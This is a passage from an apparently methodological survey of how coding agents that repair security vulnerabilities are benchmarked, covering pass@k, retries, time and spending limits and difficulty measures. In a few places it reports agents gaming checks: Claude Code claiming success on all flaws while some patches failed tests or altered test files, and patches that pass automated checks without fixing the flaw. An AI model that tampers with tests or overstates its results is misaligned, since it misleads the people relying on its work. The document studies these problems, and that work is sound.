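C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Say four of ten runs succeeded. There are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three runs, and C(6, 3) = 20 of these groups contain only failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 20/120 = 83.3%.

Putting 4/10 into the simple formula gives 78.4% instead. The simple formula in effect puts each run back before drawing the next, so one failed run can count two or three times. The estimator draws each run at most once, so the chance of drawing three failures is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 16.7%, compared with 21.6% under the simple formula.

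If the true chance is exactly 40%, the correct value is 78.4%, and the estimate of 83.3% came out a little high. Another ten runs might give three successes or six. Over many repetitions, the estimator averages exactly 78.4%, because it averages over all 120 groups of three runs that can be drawn from the ten, and each group is a set of three independent runs. The simple formula would average only 74.1%, since unlucky results lower it by more than equally lucky results raise it. With three runs instead of ten, the simple formula would average 64.5%. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that the simple formula is biased.

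All of this assumes independent runs. According to *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, this means that every run starts with a fresh environment and history, and the agent gets no feedback from earlier runs. The team replaces a run only if the infrastructure broke down, and counts a mistake, a refusal or an exhausted budget as a failure.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against calculating pass@k with the number of unit tests as n and the number passed as c. A single patch that passes 4 of 10 tests would then have a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 would have 100%, although neither patch works. The paper calls the correct calculation "reliability@k", a misleading name because the measure still requires only one success in k runs.

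### Success in every run

A user who plans to run the agent once on each new flaw may care more about how often all k runs succeed. If each run has a 40% chance of success, three runs all succeed with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. With c successes in n runs, the estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which for four successes in ten runs and k = 3 gives 4/120 = 3.3%.

*Bank-World* (2026) reports this measure for eight runs on each of 25 banking tasks. In one of its two settings, Grok completed 22 tasks at least once but none in all eight runs. Sol completed 14 at least once and five in all eight runs. Grok is the better choice for someone who can test eight results and keep the best, and Sol for someone who needs the same result each time.

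### Easy and hard tasks

Each vulnerability has its own p. Using a benchmark's average success rate as p gives the wrong answer if some vulnerabilities are harder than others. The two cases below have the same average success rate for a single run.

| Ten vulnerabilities | One run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 40% chance | 40% | 78.4% | 6.4% |
| The agent always fixes four and never fixes the other six | 40% | 40% | 40% |

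Most benchmarks fall between two extremes: all tasks are equally hard for a model, or the model solves each task either always or never. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on game software, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 both solved 34.7% of tasks in an average run. If all the tasks were equally hard, each model would solve 72.2% at least once in three runs and 4.2% all three times. Kimi-K3 actually solved 51.4% at least once and 15.3% all three times, while GLM-5.2 solved 48.6% and 22.2%.

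When tasks differ in difficulty, using their average success rate to estimate results over several runs always makes pass@k too high and the chance that every run succeeds too low. Researchers should therefore calculate both measures for each task and then average them across tasks.

Unequal tasks can also reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three problems. One system solves them with chances of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, the other with chances of 5%, 10% and 25%. The first averages 53% in a single run and the second 13%. From 11 runs on, the second is ahead, because the first system still almost never solves its hardest problem. (The paper puts the crossover at roughly 20 runs.)

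Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, found the same effect on ordinary Python bugs. Their agent, running GPT-5.4-mini, passed on 268 of 449 first tries (59.7%). When they restarted it on the 181 failures with the same prompt, it passed on 54 (29.8%). The rate was lower because the failures came disproportionately from the harder bugs. Together, the two tries solved 71.7% of the bugs, below the 83.8% that the simple formula predicts.

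### BountyBench, Team Atlanta and one-shot tests

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents on 40 vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid rewards. To pass, a patch must stop the exploit while the system's tests and health checks still succeed. One vulnerability, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let a user delete another organisation's project. One successful patch added a condition that limited the delete command to projects of the user's own organisation.

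Each agent had up to three independent runs per vulnerability, with one submission per run, and stopped after its first success. Codex CLI fixed 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities (90%) with either o3-high or o4-mini, the best Patch score in 2025. Claude Code fixed 87.5%, and the five simpler agents that the team built fixed 35 to 60%.

Many of the simpler agents' failures were patches that stopped the exploit but broke something else. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, the team's agent produced 34 patches that stopped the exploit, but only 24 of them passed the other checks. The evaluator also runs each set of checks three times and keeps the best score, so that a good patch is less likely to fail because of an unreliable test.

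The 90% is a success rate within three runs, and the published scores don't separate first-run fixes from later ones. If all 40 vulnerabilities were equally hard, a 53.6% chance of success per run would give 90% in three. Any differences in difficulty would raise the average single-run rate, up to 90% if the later runs added nothing. Leaving chance variation aside, the average for one run was therefore between about 54% and 90%.

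Stopping at the first success saves money, but it leaves no way to tell whether the agent would have succeeded again. The confidence intervals don't help, because Zhang and colleagues account only for chance in the choice of projects and vulnerabilities, not for variation between runs.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) also allows up to three attempts, but these are submissions within one run. The team gave ten combinations of agent and model 63 crashes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. After each submission, a script applied the patch, built the project, ran its tests and replayed the crashing input. If anything failed, the agent received the error output and could try again. Each combination ran only once per crash, so the study measures how well agents use feedback but not how consistent their results are.

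One-shot tests, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, give a model a single attempt and no feedback. When the team let models explore and revise as agents, repair rates improved only modestly overall, though these were 2025 models.

| Test | Runs per vulnerability | Submissions per run | Feedback from the checker | A vulnerability counts as fixed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one-shot test | 1 | 1 | none | the only answer passes |
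| Zhang and colleagues, BountyBench | up to 3 | 1 | none | one of the runs passes |
| Team Atlanta | 1 | up to 3 | error output | a submission passes and reviewers accept it |

### How many fixes come after the first try

*Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports first-try and final results separately. Its system, EvoRepair, runs for up to 15 turns and stops early if a turn brings no new fixes. In each turn, an agent tries every vulnerability that is still unfixed, then writes notes on what worked and what failed for use in later turns. The results below are for 230 vulnerabilities from PatchEval, where the agent is also given the location of the vulnerable code.

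| Model | Fixed in the first turn | Fixed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-123B | 119 | 216 |
| Devstral-24B | 111 | 218 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 100 | 220 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78 | 215 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 53 | 163 |

GPT-5-mini gained 137 fixes after the first turn, which raised its success rate from 33.9% to 93.5%. Devstral-123B dropped from first to third among the models. The agent carries its notes from one turn to the next, so the final figures aren't pass@15.

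Most of the gain for GPT-5-mini seems to have come from repeated attempts. The same basic agent reached 194 fixes over repeated turns without EvoRepair's notes, and the notes account for 21 more.

Ye and colleagues tested whether such notes help. They gave each failed attempt one plain retry and four retries with different information about the failure, such as a transcript or a lesson the model had written. Success rates were 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher with this information than with plain retries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For 63 of the 181 failures, none of the five retries worked.

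### Averaging over successes only

Papers often report the average number of tries an agent needed. If the average covers only successful repairs, an agent can improve it by giving up on hard vulnerabilities. Suppose two agents get up to three tries on each of ten vulnerabilities. Agent A fixes four on the first try and none of the others. Agent B fixes the same four on the first try and another four on the second. Agent A averages 1 try per successful repair and Agent B averages 1.5, although Agent B fixes twice as many vulnerabilities.

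| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 4 | 8 |
| Average tries, successes only | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average tries, all ten vulnerabilities | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Total tries for each fix | 5.5 | 2.25 |

The successes-only average makes A look more efficient, although B fixed everything that A did and four more. The third row counts each failure as three tries. *Decided or Open?* (2026), a study of program repair tools, uses a similar average with a limit of five. Both averages include failures, but they count a fix on the last try the same as a failure, so readers also need the success rate. The last row is the most useful for estimating costs because failed tries also cost money.

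Step averages have the same problem. Hu and colleagues state that their averages include failed runs. With GPT-5-mini, EvoRepair averaged 25.6 steps per run and 2.5 turns per vulnerability, so the step average covers less than half of the work.

### Retrying against the check that grades the patch

Retries are more misleading if the agent can keep submitting until it passes the check used to score it. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance on each try of writing a correct patch, a 20% chance of writing a wrong patch that passes, and a 40% chance of failing the check. It stops as soon as a patch passes.

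| | One try | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 60% | 93.6% |
| Correct patch | 40% | 62.4% |
| Wrong patch that passes | 20% | 31.2% |

The retries produce more correct patches, but the score overstates the success rate by 31 points instead of 20. In this example, a third of the accepted patches are wrong however many tries the agent gets. Feedback could raise that share, because the agent can learn from each error message what it needs to pass the check.

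Team Atlanta used the same automatic checks to give agents feedback and to accept patches, then reviewed the patches by hand. The team found that 145 of the patches that had passed were wrong, 20 to 40% depending on the agent and model. Some agents had enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the miscalculation that made it overflow. The team didn't compare first submissions with later ones, so the results don't show whether retries made wrong patches more common.

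Ye and colleagues found that retries in which the agent had seen the previous try's test results passed the target tests more often than plain retries, but the patches that passed also broke other tests more often. They noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and did not show that the test results caused it. A benchmark can guard against this problem by grading the final patch with tests that the agent never gets feedback from, such as the hidden exploits used by Iranmanesh and colleagues.

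Hidden tests also complicate pass@k, because someone has to choose which patch to use. In *ExploreRepair* (2026), three agents running GPT-5.6-Luna together fixed 40.8% of 169 vulnerabilities, while the best agent alone fixed 36.1%. To get the full 40.8%, a user would have to know which patches pass the benchmark's tests, and the system doesn't receive those results.

Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches that had passed the automatic checks. The chosen set was at least as good as the set from the best single agent involved. Three candidates per vulnerability worked best on average, and adding more didn't reliably help.

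### When retrying stops paying

*DebugHarness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many steps successful repairs take. Its agent uses a debugger and can take up to 75 steps, called iterations, on each of SEC-bench's 200 CVE tasks. The agent fixed over 70% of the vulnerabilities within 30 iterations and about 90% in the end. Beyond 40 iterations, the chance of a successful repair dropped sharply.

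Sun and colleagues think that an agent still working at iteration 40 is probably following a wrong explanation of the flaw. If so, a fresh start, like the restarts in Meta's patch generator, might help. But the drop could also occur because the easier vulnerabilities have already been fixed by then. In that case a fresh start would often fail too, and it might be better to hand the flaw to an engineer. Researchers could test these explanations by stopping agents at iteration 40 and randomly choosing which ones continue and which start over.

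The value of extra tries also depends on their cost. Hu and colleagues divide the percentage growth in fixes from each turn by the percentage growth in total cost, and stop when the result falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, a turn that raises the total cost by 10% must raise the number of fixes by at least 1%.

| Stopping threshold for GPT-5-mini | Vulnerabilities fixed | Total cost |
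|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 198 | $120.49 |
| 0.1 | 204 | $147.53 |
| None | 215 | $194.40 |

The first 198 fixes cost about $0.61 each and the last 17 about $4.35 each, about seven times as much. No single threshold suits every model. A threshold of 0.1 cut GPT-5-mini's cost by 24% but changed nothing for three of the other four models.

For a serious vulnerability, $4.35 is still very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time. The time spent reviewing the patches may matter more. If the check is weak, each round of retries adds wrong patches that pass, and someone has to find them by hand.

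## Completion time, timeouts and spending limits

Each extra attempt takes time and money, and most tests stop an agent after a set number of hours, steps or dollars. Time to patch is the time between giving an agent a vulnerability and getting a patch back. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of three measures of a repair agent, along with success rate and the cost of model use. The paper describes Atlantis, the system Team Atlanta used to win DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

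Published times are hard to compare because they include time spent compiling code and waiting for busy model providers, and because a run stopped at a limit doesn't show how long the agent would have needed.

### What the clock includes

A run's completion time includes the model's responses, the builds, the tests and any waiting for the model provider. Kim and colleagues attribute most of this time to the model and the builds. A long run therefore often means the agent rebuilt the project repeatedly or made many complicated requests.

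Completion time is a poor guide to how much work the model did, as Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. They gave 19 Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge to Claude Code and to three designs built for patching, including a workflow with a fixed sequence of steps. On one flaw in Commons Compress, a library for archive files, the fixed workflow used 7,982 tokens and took 466 seconds. Claude Code, running the same model, used 22 times as many tokens but took only 193 seconds. With a different model, the fixed workflow once took 81 minutes to produce a successful patch, using only 30,033 tokens.

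Xu and colleagues suggest that setting up containers, running fuzzers and executing tests can take longer than the model calls. Systems that build and test after every change incur this delay each time.

Claude Code saved time partly by testing less, since it was not required to run every check before stopping. It reported success on all 19 flaws, but three of its patches failed the functional tests or altered test files. One of the flaws, in the coordination service ZooKeeper, let a malformed server address cause an endless loop. Claude Code made one change and stopped before trying all the inputs that trigger the loop.

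Waiting for the model provider can also add time. Providers limit how many tokens a customer may use per minute, so an agent may be slow because other agents in the same system are busy. Anthropic's usual limits were too low for the competition, where up to eight software projects arrived at once, and the organisers negotiated limits more than four times as high. Even so, Team Atlanta had to divide the allowance between the parts of its system, giving 300,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4 per minute to the patching part and 1,125,000 to one of the bug-finding parts.

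Completion time also depends on when timing starts. When Kim and colleagues measured single agents, they gave each one a known vulnerability, so the time doesn't include finding it. In the competition, finding and fixing vulnerabilities shared one deadline.

These times exclude human review and the release of a new version. Shen and colleagues cite a Google Project Zero finding that security vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021, so an agent that writes the patch in ten minutes instead of twenty would hardly change the total.

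### Speed in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the competition's final, each system had 6 hours for a project if a recent code change had introduced the flaws, and 12 hours if the flaws could be anywhere in the code. The first practice round had allowed 48 hours for the recent-change type of project.

Within these deadlines, faster patches earned more points through a time multiplier. For its size, Kim and colleagues refer to the organisers' scoring guide. They give the formula for a whole challenge:

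challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + report assessment + bundles)

Systems earn discovery points for finding flaws and repair points for fixing them. They earn report assessment points for judging whether warnings from code scanners are correct, and bundle points for linking related submissions, such as a patch and the input that triggers the flaw. The accuracy multiplier lowers the whole score if a system makes wrong submissions, which discourages teams from submitting untested patches just to be early.

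The penalty was fairly mild in practice. Only 44% of the submissions by Theori, the third-placed team, were accurate. Its points in the four categories add up to 227.0, and its final score was 210.7, a loss of about 7%. (A wrong patch also earned no repair points, so carelessness cost more than the multiplier alone suggests.)

### How long 34 repairs took

Kim and colleagues timed seven repair agents on the same type of machine, using 34 flaws from the last practice round (16 in C and 18 in Java). The team had continued to develop its own agents after the round, so those agents' success rates are probably too high, but the results still give an idea of how much repair times vary.

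An agent called Vincent fixed all 34 flaws. Its patches took from just under four minutes to 30 minutes, with a median of about eight minutes and a mean of 10.5. Vincent averaged 6.6 minutes on the C flaws and 14.0 on the Java flaws, but it is unclear from the published times whether the Java flaws were harder to fix or the Java projects took longer to build.

Agents also differed greatly in how long they took to repair the same flaw. One vulnerability in Tika, a tool that extracts text from documents, let an attacker run code. The agent ClaudeLike fixed it in about three minutes, while Martian took 32.

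The published summary covers only successful repairs, which makes weak agents look faster, just as it makes them seem to need fewer tries. Aider averaged 9.1 minutes and Vincent 10.5, but Aider fixed only 18 of the 34 flaws. On those 18, Vincent averaged 9.6 minutes. Most of Aider's apparent lead comes from the other 16 flaws, which took Vincent 11.6 minutes on average and which Aider's average leaves out.

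### Runs that hit a limit

A run is censored if a limit ends it before the agent finishes. We then know only that the agent would have needed more time than it had.

Suppose an agent works on ten vulnerabilities with a limit of 60 minutes each. It fixes six of them, after 5, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 35 minutes. On another, it finishes after 25 minutes with a wrong patch. The harness stops the other three runs at 60 minutes. The table shows these results and what they would have been with a 15-minute limit.

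| Measure | 60-minute limit | 15-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, of all ten | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Fixed, of the runs that finished | 6 of 7 (86%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Mean time, successes only | 15 minutes | 8.75 minutes |
| Mean time, all ten runs | 29.5 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total running time for each fix | 49 minutes | 31 minutes |

The agent is less useful with the shorter limit because it fixes two fewer vulnerabilities, but all the other rows improve. The finished-only rate rises to 100% because the shorter limit also stops the run that would have produced the wrong patch. A paper that reported only this rate and the mean time of the successes would make the agent look better with the shorter limit.

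The mean over all ten runs is more accurate but still too low, because it counts each timeout as 60 minutes. The true mean could be 35 minutes or several hours.

The last row measures something different. Shorter limits can be efficient because they stop runs that would fail anyway. Someone with thousands of minor flaws to fix and a fixed amount of computing time might reasonably prefer the 15-minute limit, while someone with one serious flaw to fix would want the agent to continue.

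With unlimited time, the agent might fix anywhere from none to all three of the unfinished cases, so its eventual success rate on these ten cases lies between 60% and 90%.

### The share fixed by a given time

A fuller report gives the share of all vulnerabilities that the agent had fixed by each point in time:

share fixed by time t = number fixed within t minutes / number of all vulnerabilities

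The invented agent has fixed 10% of the vulnerabilities after 5 minutes, 30% after 10, 40% after 15, 50% after 20 and 60% from 35 minutes onwards. A curve of these percentages shows the success rate for every time limit up to 60 minutes. Timeouts and wrong patches stay in the denominator, so an agent can't improve its curve by giving up. The curve also gives a typical time, which is how long the agent takes to fix half of the vulnerabilities. Here that is 20 minutes, and it would be the same with any limit of 20 minutes or more.

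The times that Kim and colleagues published for each flaw are detailed enough to calculate such curves. The table shows three of their agents.

| Time | Aider | Prism | Vincent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 of 34 | 0 of 34 | 3 of 34 |
| 10 minutes | 13 of 34 | 12 of 34 | 22 of 34 |
| 15 minutes | 15 of 34 | 20 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| 20 minutes | 18 of 34 | 23 of 34 | 30 of 34 |
| 30 minutes | 18 of 34 | 29 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
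| 60 minutes | 18 of 34 | 33 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

Aider has fixed more flaws than either of the other agents after five minutes, but far fewer after an hour. Unlike the others, it doesn't revise its patches repeatedly, so it either succeeds early or not at all. Prism uses slower reasoning models and several cooperating agents, and it has fixed nothing after five minutes. A benchmark with a 10-minute limit would rank Aider slightly above Prism, although Prism fixes nearly twice as many flaws in an hour.

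These curves come from a single run of each agent on each flaw, so differences of one or two flaws mean little. Using them to estimate results under a shorter time limit assumes that the agent would have worked the same way. An agent told it has only ten minutes may skip some tests and submit earlier.

The calculation is simple when every run has the same time limit. A spending limit complicates it because runs end at different times. If an agent reaches its spending limit after 12 minutes, nobody knows whether it would have fixed the flaw by minute 30. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that those who leave have the same prospects as those who stay. This assumption is doubtful for repair agents, since an agent that spends its budget unusually fast may well be stuck. It is safer to plot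 the share of flaws fixed against money spent, or to state that the curve applies only under that budget.

### Limits in use

Published tests limit agents in different units and by very different amounts.

| Study and agent | Limit for one vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, EviRepair | 3 hours for diagnosis and 2 hours for patching |
| Shi and colleagues, Codex and OpenCode | 5 hours in total |
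| Hu and colleagues, EvoRepair | 100 steps or $3, whichever comes first |
| Shen and colleagues, most agents on PatchBench | $5 |
| Shen and colleagues, Atlantis on PatchBench | $20, as $5 for each of four parts |
| Zhang and colleagues, the team's own agents on BountyBench | 50 model calls per run |

A time limit favours systems that do several things at once. EviRepair and the two agents it is compared with each get five hours, but EviRepair runs three specialised agents in parallel during diagnosis, so it can fit more model use into an hour than an agent that does the same analyses one after another. However, EviRepair can spend at most two hours on the patch, while Codex can divide its five hours freely.

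Step limits don't depend on the speed of the machine or the provider. This is useful for Hu and colleagues, who worked on 32 vulnerabilities at a time on one server, where the runs could slow each other down. But a step can be a one-line search or a complete build, and some models take many more steps than others. With EvoRepair, DeepSeek-v3.1 averaged 76 steps and GPT-5-mini averaged 26. A limit of 100 steps hardly affects GPT-5-mini, but it probably stopped many of DeepSeek's runs. If so, DeepSeek would have averaged more than 76 steps without the limit.

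Spending limits are closest to what a user cares about, but the same sum buys different amounts of work with different models. At the prices Hu and colleagues list, $3 buys about 11 million input tokens with DeepSeek-v3.1 and 30 million with the smaller Devstral-24B. Prices also change, so $3 may buy much more or much less work a year later.

Studies also differ in how they score unfinished work. Hu and colleagues mark a run as failed if it exceeds either limit. In their experiment on spending, Shen and colleagues instead graded the agent's patch as it stood at each limit. An agent that reaches the spending limit while still testing a good patch would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

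### Raising the limit from $5 to $25

With a tight spending limit, a benchmark may measure how little an agent spends instead of how well it repairs vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues tested this on PatchBench by giving three agents up to $25 per task, five times the usual amount, and grading their patches after every $5 spent. The percentages in the table cover all 213 tasks and are based on PatchBench's full set of checks.

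| Agent | Solved at $5 | Highest rate up to $25 | Out of money at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% | 8.9% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% | 5.6% |

Codex reached its highest success rate with a $15 limit and did no better at $25. It reached the $5 limit on about 14 tasks and solved about five more when the limit was higher. Across all three agents, about 45 runs reached the $5 limit, and raising it produced about 13 more solutions.

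Shen and colleagues conclude that budget isn't what holds the agents back, and the evidence for this is good for these agents working in their usual way. With a $25 limit, no agent ran out of money on more than 1.4% of tasks (about three of 213), so very few runs were cut short that could have changed the result. PatchBench's $5 limit therefore lowers the agents' scores by only about one to two points, far less than the stricter checks do.

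More than 90% of the runs ended before they reached $5, so a higher limit wouldn't have affected them, and the plateau doesn't rule out that more computing could help. The agents mostly stopped because they treated the task as finished. Codex's patches nearly always stopped the original proof of concept (PoC), so even in most of the tasks it failed, the crash it had been asked to fix was gone. It couldn't see the additional checks, so it had little indication that the patch was incomplete.

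The agents might have achieved more with the same money by spending it differently, for example on repeated runs or on searching for further inputs that break the patch. The experiment also tested them only at medium reasoning effort, not at higher settings.

RoboDuck solved 29.6% of tasks, the fewest of all 11 agents, and reached the $5 limit in only 2.3%. Its software ends the run if a patch can't be applied and no earlier one is in place, and lets the model stop early when its confidence is low. Raising RoboDuck's spending limit would do little unless these stopping rules also changed.

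The experiment also doesn't show what happens below $5, although many benchmarks set lower limits. The original SEC-bench experiments allowed $1.50 or less. The costs Kim and colleagues published give some idea of the effect. Their seven agents produced 192 successful patches on the 34 flaws. A limit of $1.50 would have removed 17 of these patches (about 9%), and a limit of $5 would have removed two (about 1%). The tasks and model prices were different from PatchBench's, but both studies suggest that $5 is enough for nearly all the repairs these agents can manage in one run.

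### The two-minute stall in Claude Code

A run can also reach its time limit because of a fault unrelated to the agent's ability. Le and colleagues noticed that some of their Claude Code runs took tens of minutes longer than the builds and tests required. When they ran the same commands by hand in the same container, each command finished in under a second.

The team found the problem by comparing the time each case took with the record of requests sent to the models. The agent's transcript contained no sign of it. The requests passed through LiteLLM, a program that forwards each one to the right provider, which the team had set up for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model doing the repairs. But before each shell command, Claude Code sent a request to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether the command was safe. LiteLLM had no route to that model under the name Claude Code used, so Claude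 Code waited about 120 seconds for an answer, then ran the command anyway.

Le and colleagues couldn't turn off this safety request in Claude Code's settings. Instead, they used a little-known environment variable to send such requests to a model LiteLLM can reach, which almost eliminated the delay.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, Claude Code ran between 4 and 29 shell commands per task, and the successful runs with published times took between 3 and 12 minutes. The two-minute stall on each command would have added between 8 and 58 minutes per task. With a 60-minute limit, an agent that needed 30 commands would have spent the whole hour waiting.

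The delay affects large projects most, because the agent has to search more folders and run more tests. A researcher who didn't know about the delay would see the agent do well on small projects and run out of time on large ones, and might easily conclude that the model can't handle large codebases.

Slow builds cause a similar problem even when the harness works correctly. Building a large C or C++ project can use up the time limit before the agent has tested its first patch. Le and colleagues avoided this by including only projects that they could build and test in under half an hour. This left out some of the largest programs, so the scores may not apply to them.

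### Benchmarks that don't state their timeouts

Readers can allow for such effects only if they know the time limit. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, five are used to test language-model agents. According to the survey's text, only two of the five, PatchAgent and SWE-bench, document their timeouts, but its summary table also lists a third, Agentless. By either count, SEC-bench and MultiSWE-bench do not document theirs, and none of the benchmarks checks for hidden requests to other models.

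SEC-bench's original experiments had published limits on steps and spending, but these don't show how long a build could take or what happened to a run when a command hung. The step limit doesn't protect against a stall like the one in Claude Code, because each delayed command still counts as one step.

### Separate labels for failures

Le and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the reason for each failure as well as the success rate. Their labels include a failed build, a failed regression test, a failed developer's test, a timeout and a pipeline error (a fault in the harness or the grading). Separating these failures matters because each calls for a different response.

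| What happened | Label | What to do with the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished, and its patch failed a check | Wrong patch, with the name of the check | Count it as a failure |
| The agent was still working normally at the limit | Timeout | Count it as a failure under that limit, and state the limit |
| The harness stalled, or couldn't insert the tests | Pipeline error | Fix the harness and run the task again |

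The table of outcomes from Kim and colleagues lacks these labels. It uses the same cross for a patch that didn't compile, a patch that left the flaw in place and a run that exceeded the time limit. Readers therefore can't tell how many of Aider's 16 crosses were timeouts, or whether a longer limit might have helped it.

A "timeout" label should also specify whether the agent or the program ran out of time, because some vulnerabilities make a program hang. The AI Cyber Challenge accepted such flaws, and they make up three of the 22 in a test set that Team Atlanta later built for itself. If a patched program still hangs on the PoC, the test log will show a timeout, but the result should be labeled a wrong patch.

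The main risk of separate labels is that researchers can use them to discard failures they don't like, for example by calling a slow run a pipeline error. The cause of a slow run isn't always obvious. A build that takes 50 minutes may be slow because the project is huge, the machine was overloaded or the agent broke the build settings. Researchers should decide on the rules before they see the results, and publish how many runs fall under each label. They should also repeat runs affected by pipeline errors instead of dropping them. Stalls are more common on large projects, so dropping those runs would leave easier tasks and raise the score.

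Mislabelled failures can do harm beyond the benchmark, because developers also train new models on records of agent runs. Le and colleagues point out that if a correct repair is recorded as a failure because of a timeout or a harness fault, training on that record discourages the model from doing what worked. The stalls that lower an agent's score on large projects could therefore also make later models worse at repairing those projects.

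## How vulnerability difficulty is defined and how results vary with it

A repair agent's score depends heavily on how hard the tested vulnerabilities are. Researchers define difficulty in four main ways, none of which is standard.

| Definition | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reference patch | how many lines, separate edits or files the official fix changes | a short fix can be hard to work out |
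| Expert rating | how hard specialists think the flaw is | the rating may be about attacking the flaw instead of fixing it |
| Distance between crash and cause | how far the fix is from the place where the program failed | it works only for flaws that cause a crash |
| Share of agents that fail | how many of the tested agents couldn't fix the flaw | it changes with the agents tested |

### Size of the reference patch

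The most detailed results by patch size come from PatchEval, a 2025 benchmark with 230 runnable vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. Its researchers went through each official fix by hand and removed every change unrelated to the vulnerability. Otherwise, a two-line fix committed with a big clean-up would count as a large patch.

Ten language models and three agents were given the vulnerable function and each wrote one patch per vulnerability. A patch had to stop the exploit and pass the functional tests. The table shows the average repair rate of all 13 systems, calculated from the counts in *PATCHEVAL*.

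| Official fix | Vulnerabilities | Average repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 lines | 59 | 32.5% |
| up to 10 lines | 44 | 23.6% |
| up to 20 lines | 62 | 13.4% |
| up to 50 lines | 46 | 10.0% |
| more than 50 lines | 19 | 2% |
| one file | 202 | 20.5% |
| two files | 21 | 6.2% |
| three or more files | 7 | 0% |

The success rate averaged 7.7% across all 65 fixes longer than 20 lines. The systems also did worse when a fix needed more separate edits, repairing 25.3% of the flaws that needed a single edit but 5.0% of those that needed more than three. None of the 13 systems repaired any of the vulnerabilities that spanned more than two files, though these 91 failed attempts cover only seven different flaws. Every system was given the vulnerable code, so the decline can't be due to difficulty finding the right function in the project.

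These rates are out of date. With a single attempt at each vulnerability, the best of the 13 systems repaired 53 of the 230 (23.0%). In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a new breakdown for the same benchmark, averaged over three newer models. Codex and OpenCode repaired about 56% of the vulnerabilities that needed fixes of 21 to 50 lines, and the team's own EviRepair repaired about 72%, compared with an average of 10% in 2025. The newer agents did better on these fairly large fixes than the older systems did on the smallest ones, even though they had to find the vulnerable code themselves. They also had up to five hours per task, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

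Larger fixes are still harder. EviRepair's 72% is about 7 points below its overall average, and the other two agents are about 15 points below theirs. OpenCode did best on the seven vulnerabilities with fixes in three or more files. EviRepair repaired none of those that needed changes in four or more files.

Defining difficulty by patch size leaves out the work of understanding the flaw. For example, the fix for CVE-2022-1276 in mruby is tiny, but it is hard to tell from the crash where the fix belongs.

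### Expert ratings

For VulnRepairEval, a benchmark of 23 Python vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues had security analysts sort the flaws into three difficulty tiers. An Easy flaw usually sits in a single risky function. Fixing a Medium flaw requires following data through the program and often adding new logic. A Hard flaw is a mistake in an algorithm or design, such as a cryptographic check that an attacker can bypass.

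| Model (2025) | Easy flaws repaired | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The totals fall in the expected order, but they are small and are counts rather than rates. If the Easy tier contained more flaws, it would produce more repairs even if its flaws were no easier to repair.

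The ratings also mix how hard a flaw is to find and exploit with how hard it is to fix, although a flaw can be hard to exploit and easy to fix, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues based the tiers on how complex a flaw is to discover and exploit, but the tier descriptions are partly about the fix.

### Severity scores

Severity scores are even less suitable as a measure of repair difficulty. A CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. It doesn't account for how much code has to change or how hard the cause is to find.

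Two flaws in VulnRepairEval show that a more severe vulnerability can be easier to repair. CVE-2017-16615 lets an attacker run code through an unsafely loaded configuration file, which is among the most serious kinds of flaw. The fix replaces one risky function, and four of the 12 models repaired it. CVE-2021-29063 involves a regular expression that can take a very long time to run. An attacker can use it only to make the program hang, but none of the 12 models repaired it.

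Severity is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. A benchmark could also weight its score by severity to show how much risk an agent removes, but that score would not measure how hard the repairs were.

### Flaws in software built around language models

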